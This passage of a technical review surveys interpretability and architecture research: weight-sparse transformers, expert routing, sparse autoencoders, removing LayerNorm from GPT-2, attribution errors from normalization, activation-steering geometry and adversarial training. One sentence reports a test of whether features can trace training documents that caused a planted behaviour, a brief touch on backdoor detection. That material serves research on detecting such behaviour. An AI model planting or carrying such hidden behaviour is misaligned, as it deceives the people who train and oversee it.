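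Another circuit tracks nested lists by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text. The team predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. This happened, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as equally capable dense ones. Gao and colleagues could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and some neurons in the harder circuits still had several functions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists scale and the amount of computation as open problems.

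Small circuits can also be misleading. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the size advantage, although it was weaker on one of his three tasks. He then searched for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found one with more than 95% accuracy and about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for a sensible pronoun task.

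In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences whose two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. Many of the circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on those sentences, so it must have used a different method from those circuits. Drori attributes the failures to the search procedure and draws no conclusion about sparse training.

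Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided that search by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and checked whether this recovered the lost performance. They then did the opposite to catch overly broad rules. The table shows the share of nonzero weights whose rule passed.

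| Model | On the text used to write the rule | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two short-story models, 9.6% against 1.5%, because they have the same architecture apart from the sparsity constraint. It supports the claim that sparse training makes weights easier to interpret, even if the published circuits are less trustworthy than they look. Still, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model had no reliable short description.

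**Expert routing** might make neurons easier to read with no added trade-off, since developers already use mixtures of experts for efficiency. Each expert processes only some of the tokens, so fewer unrelated features need to share its neurons. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that experts are less polysemantic than dense feed-forward layers. It labels hundreds of experts automatically, without sparse autoencoders, and finds that many perform narrow linguistic or semantic operations rather than covering broad subjects. However, Beam has more than 12,500 experts, and each is a large unit whose label has to summarize the work of many neurons.

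*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a model designed to strengthen this effect. The model keeps most neurons within each expert inactive and sends tokens to the experts with the sparsest activity. On chess and ordinary text, the paper reports clear gains in interpretability at about the same performance as dense models.

### Whether tools applied after training are enough

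A developer might reasonably see no need to settle any of this before training, since sparse autoencoders work with any activation function and don't change the model's abilities. Researchers at Anthropic used them to extract as many as 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, which is far larger than any weight-sparse model. Ordinary neurons may also be easier to interpret than their reputation suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found feed-forward neurons to be as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and traced circuits through neurons directly. If this holds for most models, it weakens the case for both special activation functions and autoencoders.

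Recent tests suggest that sparse autoencoders are less reliable than their readable features make them seem. As Mack and colleagues recount, Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights in 2025 and got interpretability scores close to those for trained models. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues replaced parts of the autoencoders with noise and matched fully trained ones on automatic interpretation, probing and causal editing. High scores on these tests therefore don't prove that an autoencoder has found features the model uses. The instability that Delisle and Tan observed between training runs is further reason for doubt. Circuits built from such features can also contain thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections, as in one method that Gao and colleagues cite.

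Mack and colleagues compared the two approaches directly by building the sparse features into the model. Before each feed-forward layer, their ParityTransformer selects a small number of directions from a very large fixed set and passes on only those. The feed-forward layer therefore cannot use a feature that wasn't selected, whereas an autoencoder trained afterwards may miss features the model uses or produce ones it doesn't use. The model saves memory by computing the directions when needed instead of storing them.

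The largest version, with 1.3 billion weights, needed 6.7 times as many training tokens as a dense model with about the same loss. Each token also took 1.22 times as long, so training took about eight times as long overall. For a smaller version with about 200 million weights, training took about 14 times as long.

Experimenters had to edit fewer built-in features than autoencoder features to change the model's answer on three standard tasks. The built-in features also scored slightly higher on probing (0.80, against 0.79 and 0.77 for two kinds of autoencoder), but lower on automatic interpretation (0.80, against 0.86 and 0.89).

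The team also tested whether features could help find the training documents that caused a planted behaviour. The built-in features did about as well as autoencoder features, but neither was accurate. Because the team matched the models by loss, the dense models in these comparisons had trained on far fewer tokens, so the architecture may not explain every difference. The guarantee also doesn't cover attention. When the team put the same bottleneck before attention, interpretability got worse.

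Much of the evidence for readable architectures comes from kinds of tests that random features can also pass. The SoLU ratings, for instance, included ordinary models for comparison but no untrained ones. Tests that intervene on the model and then check new inputs are more convincing. The results for individual sparse weights are among the best available by that standard, although the models are tiny.

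Training with sparse weights requires pretraining a special model, which Leo Gao, in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls a downside that he accepts because the circuits are so clean. As a compromise, he and his colleagues have tried training a sparse model alongside a finished dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. In one test, they altered the sparse model's signal for single or double quotation marks and translated the change into a four-layer dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on colons in Python code had a weaker effect. They suggest building such a sparse counterpart only for a narrow set of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal, which would take far fewer resources than covering everything a frontier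 model does.

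## Normalization and tracing a model's output to its parts

Readable neurons and circuits help most when one can say how much each part contributed to a particular answer. The residual stream seems to make this easy, since its final vector $r$ is the sum of what the components (attention heads and feed-forward layers) wrote to it. Without normalization, the score of a token with output vector $u$ would split exactly:

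$$u \cdot r = u \cdot c_1 + u \cdot c_2 + \dots + u \cdot c_n$$

where $c_i$ is what component $i$ wrote. Researchers call this direct logit attribution.

Real models normalize $r$ first, so the output is no longer a sum of independent contributions from each component. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, and one component writes $(3, 0)$ and another $(0, 4)$. The root mean square of $(3, 4)$ is $\sqrt{(9 + 16)/2} \approx 3.54$, so RMSNorm scales the first component's 3 to $3/3.54 \approx 0.85$. Without the second component, the root mean square falls to 2.12 and the same 3 becomes 1.41.

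The usual workaround is to freeze the divisor, so that every component is divided by the 3.54 of the original run. If a token's score depends only on the first coordinate, this method credits the first component with 0.85 and the second with nothing. But deleting the second component raises the score by 0.57, so its direct effect is really $-0.57$. (A direct effect leaves out anything that passes through later components.)

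One might expect the problem to fade in a large model, where each component supplies little of the sum. It doesn't, because small components also have small effects. For a small component $c$ and a total score $z$,

$$\text{direct effect} \approx \text{attribution} - \frac{c \cdot r}{\|r\|^2}\,z$$

where the fraction is the share of the stream's length that the component supplies. If a head supplies 1% of the length and the score is 20, the correction is 0.2. An attribution of 0.6 then stands for a direct effect of about 0.4.

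*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared attributions with direct effects for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 texts. The average error was 49% of the average effect.

Deleting a component and normalizing again gives its correct direct effect and takes little compute. But these effects don't add up to the score. In the example, they are 0.85 and $-0.57$, which sum to 0.28, while the score is 0.85. Normalization inside the network causes a related problem for circuits, because each component changes the divisor for almost everything after it.

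### Taking LayerNorm out after training

Most of LayerNorm is harmless. As Heimersheim (2024) explains in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, one can fold the subtraction of the mean, the gain and the bias into neighbouring weights. Only the division by each token's own standard deviation has to stay. He removed that division from GPT-2 Small, and Baroni and colleagues, with Heimersheim on the team, extended the method to all four GPT-2 models, up to GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion weights. They replaced LayerNorm with

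$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\bar\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is a constant, the average standard deviation over many tokens at the moment of replacement.

Replacing every LayerNorm at once ruins the model, so the team replaced them one at a time while fine-tuning on web text. In GPT-2 Small, they started at step 20 with the normalization before the first feed-forward layer and moved up one layer every two steps. They then did the same for the inputs to queries and keys, and after that for the inputs to values. They replaced the final normalization last, at step 104, and continued fine-tuning to step 300. An extra loss term pushed the standard deviations of different tokens towards each other, so that one constant could replace them all.

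The table compares the results with control models that were fine-tuned for the same number of steps but kept LayerNorm. The losses are on held-out web text.

| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | Loss with LayerNorm | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 157 million | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 259 million | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| GPT-2 Large | 310 million | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| GPT-2 XL | 413 million | 2.480 | 2.505 |

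For GPT-2 XL the increase is about 0.03, or 2.6% in perplexity, and longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap. The number of weights grows twelvefold from the smallest model to the largest, while the fine-tuning data grows only 2.6-fold, which is encouraging for larger models. But the team acknowledges in a summary post, also titled *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, that four models are too few for a reliable scaling law. Larger models were also harder to convert. Gradients often exploded, especially when the team removed normalization from the values, and the team had to retune the settings.

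GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm also failed severely on a few inputs. On a broader collection of text, its average loss was 130, compared with 2.47 for the control. Three of 10,000 samples caused this. They contained characters such as tabs and page breaks that never occurred in the fine-tuning text, and the loss on some single tokens reached about 5 million. Tabs are common in computer code, so developers would need to take this failure seriously.

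### Which tools improved

The error of direct logit attribution fell to 0%, as it must when only a fixed linear map remains between the final residual stream and the output scores. The method still covers only direct effects, so a head that changes the answer by feeding a later feed-forward layer is as hard to trace as before.

Removing LayerNorm also kept the first token's vector from growing unusually long. In GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, the vector's length jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer. Without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500 throughout. The extra loss term encourages this, but the same change appeared in runs without that term. Attention sinks weakened much less. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55% to 45%, which fits the earlier evidence that sinks can occur without massive activations.

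**Attribution patching** did not improve, which surprised the team. It is a fast approximation to activation patching, in which researchers run a model on one prompt, replace an activation $a$ with its value $a'$ from another prompt, and see how the output $f$ changes. Testing thousands of activations this way takes thousands of runs. Attribution patching instead estimates all the changes at once from the gradient:

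$$f(a') - f(a) \approx \nabla f(a) \cdot (a' - a)$$

The estimate is good if $f$ is nearly linear between the two values, but normalization can be far from linear. RMSNorm turns $(3, 0)$ into $(1.41, 0)$, and slightly lengthening or shortening the input doesn't change the output, so the gradient in that direction is zero. If the input is swapped for $(-3, 0)$, the estimated change is therefore zero, but the output flips to $(-1.41, 0)$.

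For this reason, researchers had suspected that normalization caused much of the error. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. Without LayerNorm, the error was about the same as in the control, if anything slightly larger. The main obstacle is probably the curvature of softmax and the activation functions, which remain when normalization is removed.

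### Confidence neurons

Some neurons in the last feed-forward layer have large output weights but barely change the ranking of the possible next tokens. Stolfo and colleagues proposed in 2024 that these neurons adjust the model's confidence through the final normalization. The neurons write in directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero, which lengthens the residual stream vector. The normalization then divides by a larger number, and all the token scores shrink together.

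In the example, the component that wrote $(0, 4)$ makes the model less confident without changing its preferred answer. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and their scores are plus and minus the first coordinate. With the component, the scores are 0.85 and $-0.85$, and the first token gets a probability of 85%. Without it, the scores are 1.41 and $-1.41$, and the probability is 94%.

Replacing the normalization with a constant disables this mechanism. Fixing any of the three strongest confidence neurons at its average value raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but made no difference in the version without LayerNorm. That version was also overconfident. The entropy of its predictions, which measures how evenly they spread over the possible tokens, fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034.

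Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of these neurons is not the only cause, because the increase in overconfidence was so large. A second cause may lie in training. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, proved that without a final normalization, the loss rewards a longer final vector $h$ whenever the correct token is ahead:

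$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L} \cdot h \le -(1 - p)\,m$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the correct token and $m > 0$ is its lead in score over the next-best token. The left side is negative, so a small training step lengthens $h$. With two tokens and a lead of 2, the correct one has a probability of 88%. Doubling $h$ doubles the lead and raises the probability to 98%, although the model has learned nothing new about the text. With a final normalization, the left side is zero, so lengthening $h$ no longer raises the probability. In small models trained without one, the scores grew rapidly, and a penalty that held the length of $h$ near a fixed target largely stopped the growth. The team did not measure calibration, so the link to overconfidence in GPT-2 is an inference.

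For most purposes, the safest choice is to keep the final normalization and remove the others, but only the final one makes direct logit attribution inexact.

### Whether this carries over to current models

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and uses LayerNorm. Most current models, including Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma, use RMSNorm instead, according to Sebastian Raschka's *RMSNorm*. This changes little in principle, because LayerNorm without its gain and bias is RMSNorm applied after subtracting the mean. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) uses this fact to rewrite LayerNorm models in RMSNorm form. Both kinds of model have the same attribution problem, and one would have to remove the same step from each.

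Kanavalau and colleagues have the most relevant evidence on RMSNorm. They trained models with RMSNorm and SwiGLU on children's stories and faded the normalization out during training:

$$g\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) + (1 - g)\,c\,(\tilde\gamma \odot h)$$

The gate $g$ falls from 1 to 0, $c$ is a constant and $\tilde\gamma$ is a learned gain. Removing all but the final normalization raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%, and removing that one too raised it by 0.8% to 1.8%. The largest of these models had only 30 million weights. With every normalization removed from GPT-2 XL, the same approach gave a loss of 2.65 on the broad text collection where the earlier version had averaged 130, so that failure is avoidable. The team measured loss and speed but did not test interpretability tools.

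Nobody seems to have published a removal of normalization from a current model with billions of weights. Baroni and colleagues started on Pythia, another family of open models, but ran out of time. They later retitled their paper *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. Baroni, Khara and colleagues still list removal beyond GPT-2 XL as an open question in conference slides from April 2026.

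Massive activations could make it harder to replace normalization with a constant divisor. In the earlier example of 4,096 coordinates, RMSNorm reduced an entry of 1,000 to 63.9. A constant divisor that suits ordinary tokens would leave it at 1,000. Kanavalau and colleagues say they have not tested their method on the large outliers of modern models. Gated models, which have far smaller outliers, may be easier to convert, but this is untested.

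Other current design choices add more divisions. QK-norm makes it harder to explain why a head attended to a certain token, because after the division a query is no longer the sum of separate contributions. It doesn't affect direct logit attribution, because it lies outside the direct path from a component to the output. Sandwich normalization, as in Beam, rescales the combined output of all heads before it enters the residual stream. One can still attribute a score to the whole attention sublayer, but splitting that score among the heads raises the original problem again. These are arguments from the formulas, and there appear to be no measurements of how large the errors are.

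### Choosing a different part before training

Removing normalization after training keeps its stabilizing effect during training but produces a second model. Baroni and colleagues found that the two models have similar internals, but they advise caution in using one to study the other. If a company deploys the original and auditors study a converted copy, they are studying a model that their own conversion has made overconfident and left without confidence neurons. A part chosen before training avoids this problem because people study the same model they use, but the whole training run then depends on that part.

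Removing normalization does not necessarily make a model's output easier to trace to its parts. DynamicTanh, the best-known replacement, squashes each coordinate separately, so the component that wrote $(0, 4)$ would no longer affect the one that wrote $(3, 0)$. But components that write to the same coordinate now interfere. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and the learned gain and bias left out, two components that each write 1 together give $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$, which is less than twice the 0.46 that either gives alone.

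DynamicTanh's effect on performance is also disputed. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, reported that it matches ordinary normalization in large models. Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, found that the result depends on the amount of data. In a GPT-2-style model with 64 million weights, DynamicTanh lowered the loss by 27% when training used 1 million distinct tokens, because it limited memorization, but raised it by 19% with 118 million. In Llama-style models, two of six runs failed to converge. Replacing SwiGLU with a GELU version made all three runs converge, so the choice of normalization may depend on the activation function. All of Verma's models trained on fewer than two distinct tokens per weight, far below normal practice, so these results don't refute those of Zhu and colleagues.

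Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, tried both replacing LayerNorm before training and removing it afterwards, in models the size of GPT-2 Small. He wanted a solver (a program that checks logical and arithmetical statements) to be able to prove facts about parts of the model. He first designed BandNorm, a replacement made of straight-line pieces that a solver can handle. Models trained with it from scratch had a final loss at least 0.18 above the ordinary baseline. Removing LayerNorm from a trained model with solver-friendly attention and activation functions raised the loss by only 0.0087, leaving it 0.07 above the baseline. The removal run included 5,000 extra training steps, which may have lowered the loss slightly.

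The model without normalization was also easier to verify. Its scores are linear in the final vector, so one can calculate exactly how much that vector may change before the answer does. If every coordinate can shift by at most $\epsilon$, the preferred token $y$ stays ahead of a rival $t$ exactly when

$$m > \epsilon\,\|u_y - u_t\|_1$$

where $m$ is its lead and the right-hand norm adds up the absolute differences between the two output vectors. In a tiny model with BandNorm, the solver could not settle the question for half of the inputs. In a matching model without normalization, it settled all of them.

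At GPT-2 scale, Somani proved that one circuit chooses the right closing quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set, even if each coordinate of the final vector shifts by up to 0.01. For the proof, he also had to replace learned attention heads with short programs and adjust their outputs, so the result applies only to the rebuilt model and a choice between two tokens. For a similar task with brackets, the extracted circuit had to include all 144 attention heads to match the required answers exactly.

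## Normalization, activation size and steering

Normalization also matters for activation steering, in which researchers add a steering vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$ to the residual stream $h$, giving $h' = h + \alpha v$. The usual way to get $v$ is contrastive activation addition, which starts from questions with two possible answers. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, ran each question once with the answer that shows the target behaviour and once with the other answer. They recorded the activations at the answer, $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$, and averaged the difference over $N$ questions:

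$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^+ - a_i^-\right)$$

Anything the two runs share, such as the question's topic, cancels out. The team's steerability score is the slope of a line fitted to the gap between the two answers' logits as $\alpha$ rises from −1.5 to 1.5. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model the wrong way.

### Why the angle matters

Since normalization removes nearly all information about the length of $h'$, the effect of steering depends mostly on how far adding $\alpha v$ turns $h$. Suppose $\alpha v$ has length 8 and is perpendicular to $h$. If $h$ has length 20, adding $\alpha v$ turns it by $\arctan(8/20)$, or about 22 degrees. If $h$ has length 200, it turns by only about 2 degrees. In a model of width 4,096, RMSNorm (without its gain) rescales both results to length 64. The component along $v$ is then 23.8 in the first case and 2.6 in the second. To turn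 the longer vector by 22 degrees, $\alpha v$ would need a length of 80.

More generally, if $v$ has length 1, $h$ has length $r$ and the cosine between them is $c$, the angle $\theta$ of the turn satisfies

$$\tan\theta = \frac{\alpha\sqrt{1-c^2}}{r + \alpha c}$$

Pushing $h$ in the direction it already has ($c = 1$) doesn't turn it, so the next sublayer's input barely changes. A very large $\alpha$ makes $h'$ point almost exactly along $v$, so the next sublayer gets nearly the same input for every token, and information about the context is lost. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses this limit for transformers with LayerNorm or RMSNorm. The useful range of $\alpha$ lies between these extremes and moves up as $r$ grows. On a token with a massive activation, $r$ is so large that an ordinary push does almost nothing. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*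 (2026) derives the same weakening of the push for video models.

In one experiment, normalization weakened a steering vector. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), researchers trained steering vectors for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that those at layers 23 and 24 worked worse than their neighbours. Inserting the layer-24 vector just after the next layer's input normalization, instead of before it, restored most of the lost performance. But every layer in the model has this normalization, and most layers didn't have the problem. The result also doesn't show whether the division by length or the learned gains caused the loss.

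### How activation size varies

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) notes that the norm of the residual stream generally grows exponentially with depth. Its search for the best steering layer used the same multiplier at every layer, which the paper acknowledges could have skewed the result. A steering vector computed from a layer's own activations tends to be larger where those activations are larger, which partly offsets the problem. *Angular Steering* (2025) found exponential growth in every model it tested, with different patterns even within one model family.

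Beam shrinks the stream at each addition, which should keep the stream's length roughly constant, so one value of $\alpha$ might suit many layers. This prediction is based on the formula, not on a steering test.

When steering vectors are scaled to length 1, the coefficient $\alpha$ has to account for differences in activation size. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann et al., 2025) used such vectors to change the tense of generated sentences. Llama 3.1 8B needed an $\alpha$ of 5 to 25, while Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations are generally larger, needed 100 to 250. In both models, the best $\alpha$ tended to be higher in later layers. With the right settings, steering produced well-formed sentences in the intended tense 94% of the time in Llama and 96% in Qwen. Someone who tested Qwen only with Llama's settings would probably have wrongly concluded that it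 was harder to steer.

Differences in activation length between tokens in the same layer are harder to correct, because a single $\alpha$ cannot suit all of them. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured the standard deviation of this length as a share of its average, three quarters of the way through each model. At the last token of a prompt, it was 6% to 9% in six Llama and Qwen models but 52.7% in Gemma 2 9B. If the average length is 200 and the perpendicular push is 80, then with Gemma's spread, an activation one standard deviation shorter than average turns by about 40 degrees, and one equally far above average turns by about 15.

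Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that this is because Gemma 2 normalizes the output of each sublayer, as Beam does. Two other measurements make that less certain:

- *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) includes Gemma 2 2B, which normalizes in the same places, and reports a spread of at most 14.6% in any of its eight models after the first three layers. It measured the end of an answer instead of the end of a prompt, which may explain part of the gap.
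- On generated tokens, Aparin and Gaintseva found a spread of 12.5% in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and 89.6% in the base version. The two have the same architecture, so training matters too.

### Separating angle from length

Ordinary steering changes both the angle and the length of $h$. To separate these effects, Aparin and Gaintseva compared six interventions on seven models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, using one dataset on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment. All six interventions used the same contrastive direction for a given model and dataset.

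| Intervention | Length of the vector | Angle to the concept direction |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed vector | changes | varies by token |
| Add a fixed vector, then restore the length | unchanged | varies by token |
| Add whatever each token needs to reach a target angle | changes | same for every token |
| Rotate to a target angle | unchanged | same for every token |
| Rotate by a fixed angle | unchanged | varies by token |
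| Rotate to a target angle, then rescale | multiplied by 0.9 to 1.2 | same for every token |

The first experiment tested whether the models store the concepts in the direction of their activations or in the length. Probes trained on activations rescaled to length 1 scored within one percentage point of probes trained on the originals, for every model and dataset. Probes trained on the length alone scored between 45% and 58%, close to chance. This was also true for Gemma, whose activations vary widely in length. The concepts are therefore stored in the direction, as the geometry suggests.

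Length still affected how well the steered models worked. The table shows results for rotation to a target angle, averaged over models and datasets. A higher target cosine means stronger steering. The task score measures the intended change in percentage points, and the perplexity columns show perplexity as a multiple of its value without steering.

| Target cosine | Task score, length unchanged | Task score, length × 1.2 | Perplexity, length unchanged | Perplexity, length × 1.2 |
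|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.6 | +0.8 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | +6.0 | +6.0 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | +6.7 | +7.3 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | +3.5 | +4.8 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

At a cosine of 0.7, the extra length nearly halved perplexity, but perplexity was still 83.5 times its normal level, so the model remained broken. At 0.3, where steering had already achieved most of its effect, the extra length made almost no difference. The main practical lesson is to avoid very large angles.

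Adding just enough of the concept vector to bring each token to the target angle gives the same direction as rotating it there, but makes the token's vector longer. If a token starts perpendicular to the concept, reaching a cosine of 0.7 means adding a vector about as long as the token's own, which makes the result 1.4 times as long. At high strength, addition usually had much lower perplexity than rotation and lost less accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The two methods had similar effects on the concept on average.

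Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector has more room for other information. But normalization gives the next sublayer the same input whether the vector is long or short, so the difference must arise later, as further layers add their outputs to the stream. A given addition changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one, so extra length may reduce the effect of the unusual outputs that strong steering causes.

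Results from the fixed-strength methods complicate this account. Adding a fixed vector worked about equally well with or without restoring the original length afterwards, even though these two methods also differ only in length. Rotating by a fixed angle had a similar effect on the concept at moderate strength but caused much higher perplexity at high strength. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this difference to how the rotation varies between tokens. They don't explain why length matters much more when every token reaches the same angle than when the strength is fixed.

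The last test kept the vector's length and its cosine with the concept fixed and rotated only the rest of the vector. A rotation of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) raised perplexity by roughly another 22% and lowered MMLU accuracy by just over one percentage point. The rest of the direction evidently carries information the model needs, and a large rotation towards any concept removes some of it.

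### Whether the dataset matters more than the model

Even at the right strength, steering works for some behaviours and fails for others. Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen1.5 14B Chat, and steering tended to work well or badly on the same datasets in both models. The rank correlation between the models' steerability was 0.769 on ordinary prompts and 0.586 when they added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. They concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

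A rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets, so it would have been the same even if every vector had worked half as well in Qwen as in Llama. Both models also use RMSNorm before each sublayer, so comparing them could not have shown an effect of changing the normalization.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied why steering is unreliable by examining the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets. Steering moved the model's answers in the wrong direction on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. It worked best where the individual differences $a_i^+ - a_i^-$ pointed in similar directions. These differences were about twice as long as their average $v$ on the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long on the least steerable, where they largely cancelled out when averaged.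 The variation in their lengths, relative to the average length, did not distinguish the two groups.

Changing the prompts used to build steering vectors did not help much. Braun built vectors from seven types of prompt, and they worked about equally well on average, even though some pairs of vectors for the same behaviour had a cosine similarity as low as 0.07. With every type, steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on 29% to 43% of the test questions.

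Steering also worked better where the two groups of activations overlapped less. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested this on 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They measured separation with a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

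The denominator is the total variance within the two groups. The ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76, so separation accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability. Within single models, the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. In artificial data with a known concept direction, the ratio mainly tracked how closely $v$ matched that direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This suggests that steering fails when the average difference doesn't match the concept's direction, though Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational.

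Making every activation ten times longer would leave the ratio unchanged, since its numerator and denominator would both grow a hundredfold. Activation size determines how strong the push must be, and separation, which this scaling doesn't affect, helps predict whether a push of any strength will work reliably.

The model may still matter, because separation depends on how a model represents the examples. Bhattarai and Alhanai removed the average differences between datasets, leaving only variation between models and layers on the same dataset. Steering still tended to work better where the separation was cleaner, with a correlation of 0.74 (0.56 by rank). An architecture that separates concepts more cleanly could therefore be easier to steer, but these results don't identify one.

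The steering method also has a large effect on the results. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. On the 2-billion-weight model, adding the average difference raised a concept's expression by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 2, while a method that learns how strongly to push each token raised it by 1.31. Prompting raised it by 0.96 and damaged fluency much less than adding the average difference did. Every activation-steering method that beat prompting on the concept had more side effects overall. The architecture was the same in these comparisons, so a comparison of architectures needs to use the same steering method throughout.

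### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published an experiment in which matched models are trained with different normalization, gating or activation functions and then steered. The link between architecture and steerability is therefore inferred from geometry and supported by measurements on existing trained models.

The GPT-2 models that Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned with and without LayerNorm would be a convenient place to start. Without LayerNorm's division by length, a given push changes the next sublayer's input by the same amount whether $h$ has length 20 or 200. A single $\alpha$ should then act more evenly across tokens, but normalization would no longer limit the effect of an excessive push.

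Gating may matter less for steering than its effect on massive activations suggests, because those activations occur mostly on the first token, while steering usually targets the tokens the model generates. It is harder to predict how a different activation function would affect steering, because we can't tell from the geometry how cleanly a model will learn to separate honest answers from dishonest ones.

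Researchers running any such experiment would have to match the angle by which the push turns each model's activations, not just $\alpha$. Otherwise, the model with smaller activations would look more steerable simply because the same push turned them further.

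## Activation functions, normalization and resistance to adversarial inputs

Adversarial robustness, unlike steering, has been studied in matched experiments, mostly on image classifiers. Between 2019 and 2022, several teams trained networks that differed in one part, such as the activation function, and attacked them all in the same way. They measured robustness as accuracy on the attacked images.

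### How ReLU weakens adversarial training

In adversarial training, a network learns from attacked images. This makes training a minimax problem, a minimization with a maximization inside it:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner part looks for the change $\delta$ to an image $x$ that most increases the loss $L$ for the correct label $y$, with no pixel changing by more than $\varepsilon$. The outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the attacked images. Solving the inner problem exactly is infeasible for large networks, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

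$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + a\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big)$$

Each step moves every pixel by $a$ in the direction that raises the loss, then undoes any movement beyond $\varepsilon$. More steps usually give a stronger attack but make training slower.

Adversarial training therefore uses gradients twice, once to build the attack and once to update the weights. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, argued that ReLU harms both uses because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. A neuron with an input of $-0.01$ passes on no gradient, even though a tiny change to the image could switch it on. A smooth approximation of ReLU avoids the jump:

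$$f(z) = \tfrac{1}{10}\log(1 + e^{10z}), \qquad f'(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10z}}$$

At $z = -0.01$ its slope is 0.475, so the gradient registers that the neuron is close to switching on.

To test the argument, the team trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the large photo collection ImageNet. They kept ReLU in the network and used the smooth slope only when computing gradients. During training, the attack used a single PGD step with $\varepsilon = 4$ on the 0–255 pixel scale. The final test used 200 steps.

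| Where training used the smooth slope | Accuracy on clean images | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| In building the attacks | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| In updating the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| In both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

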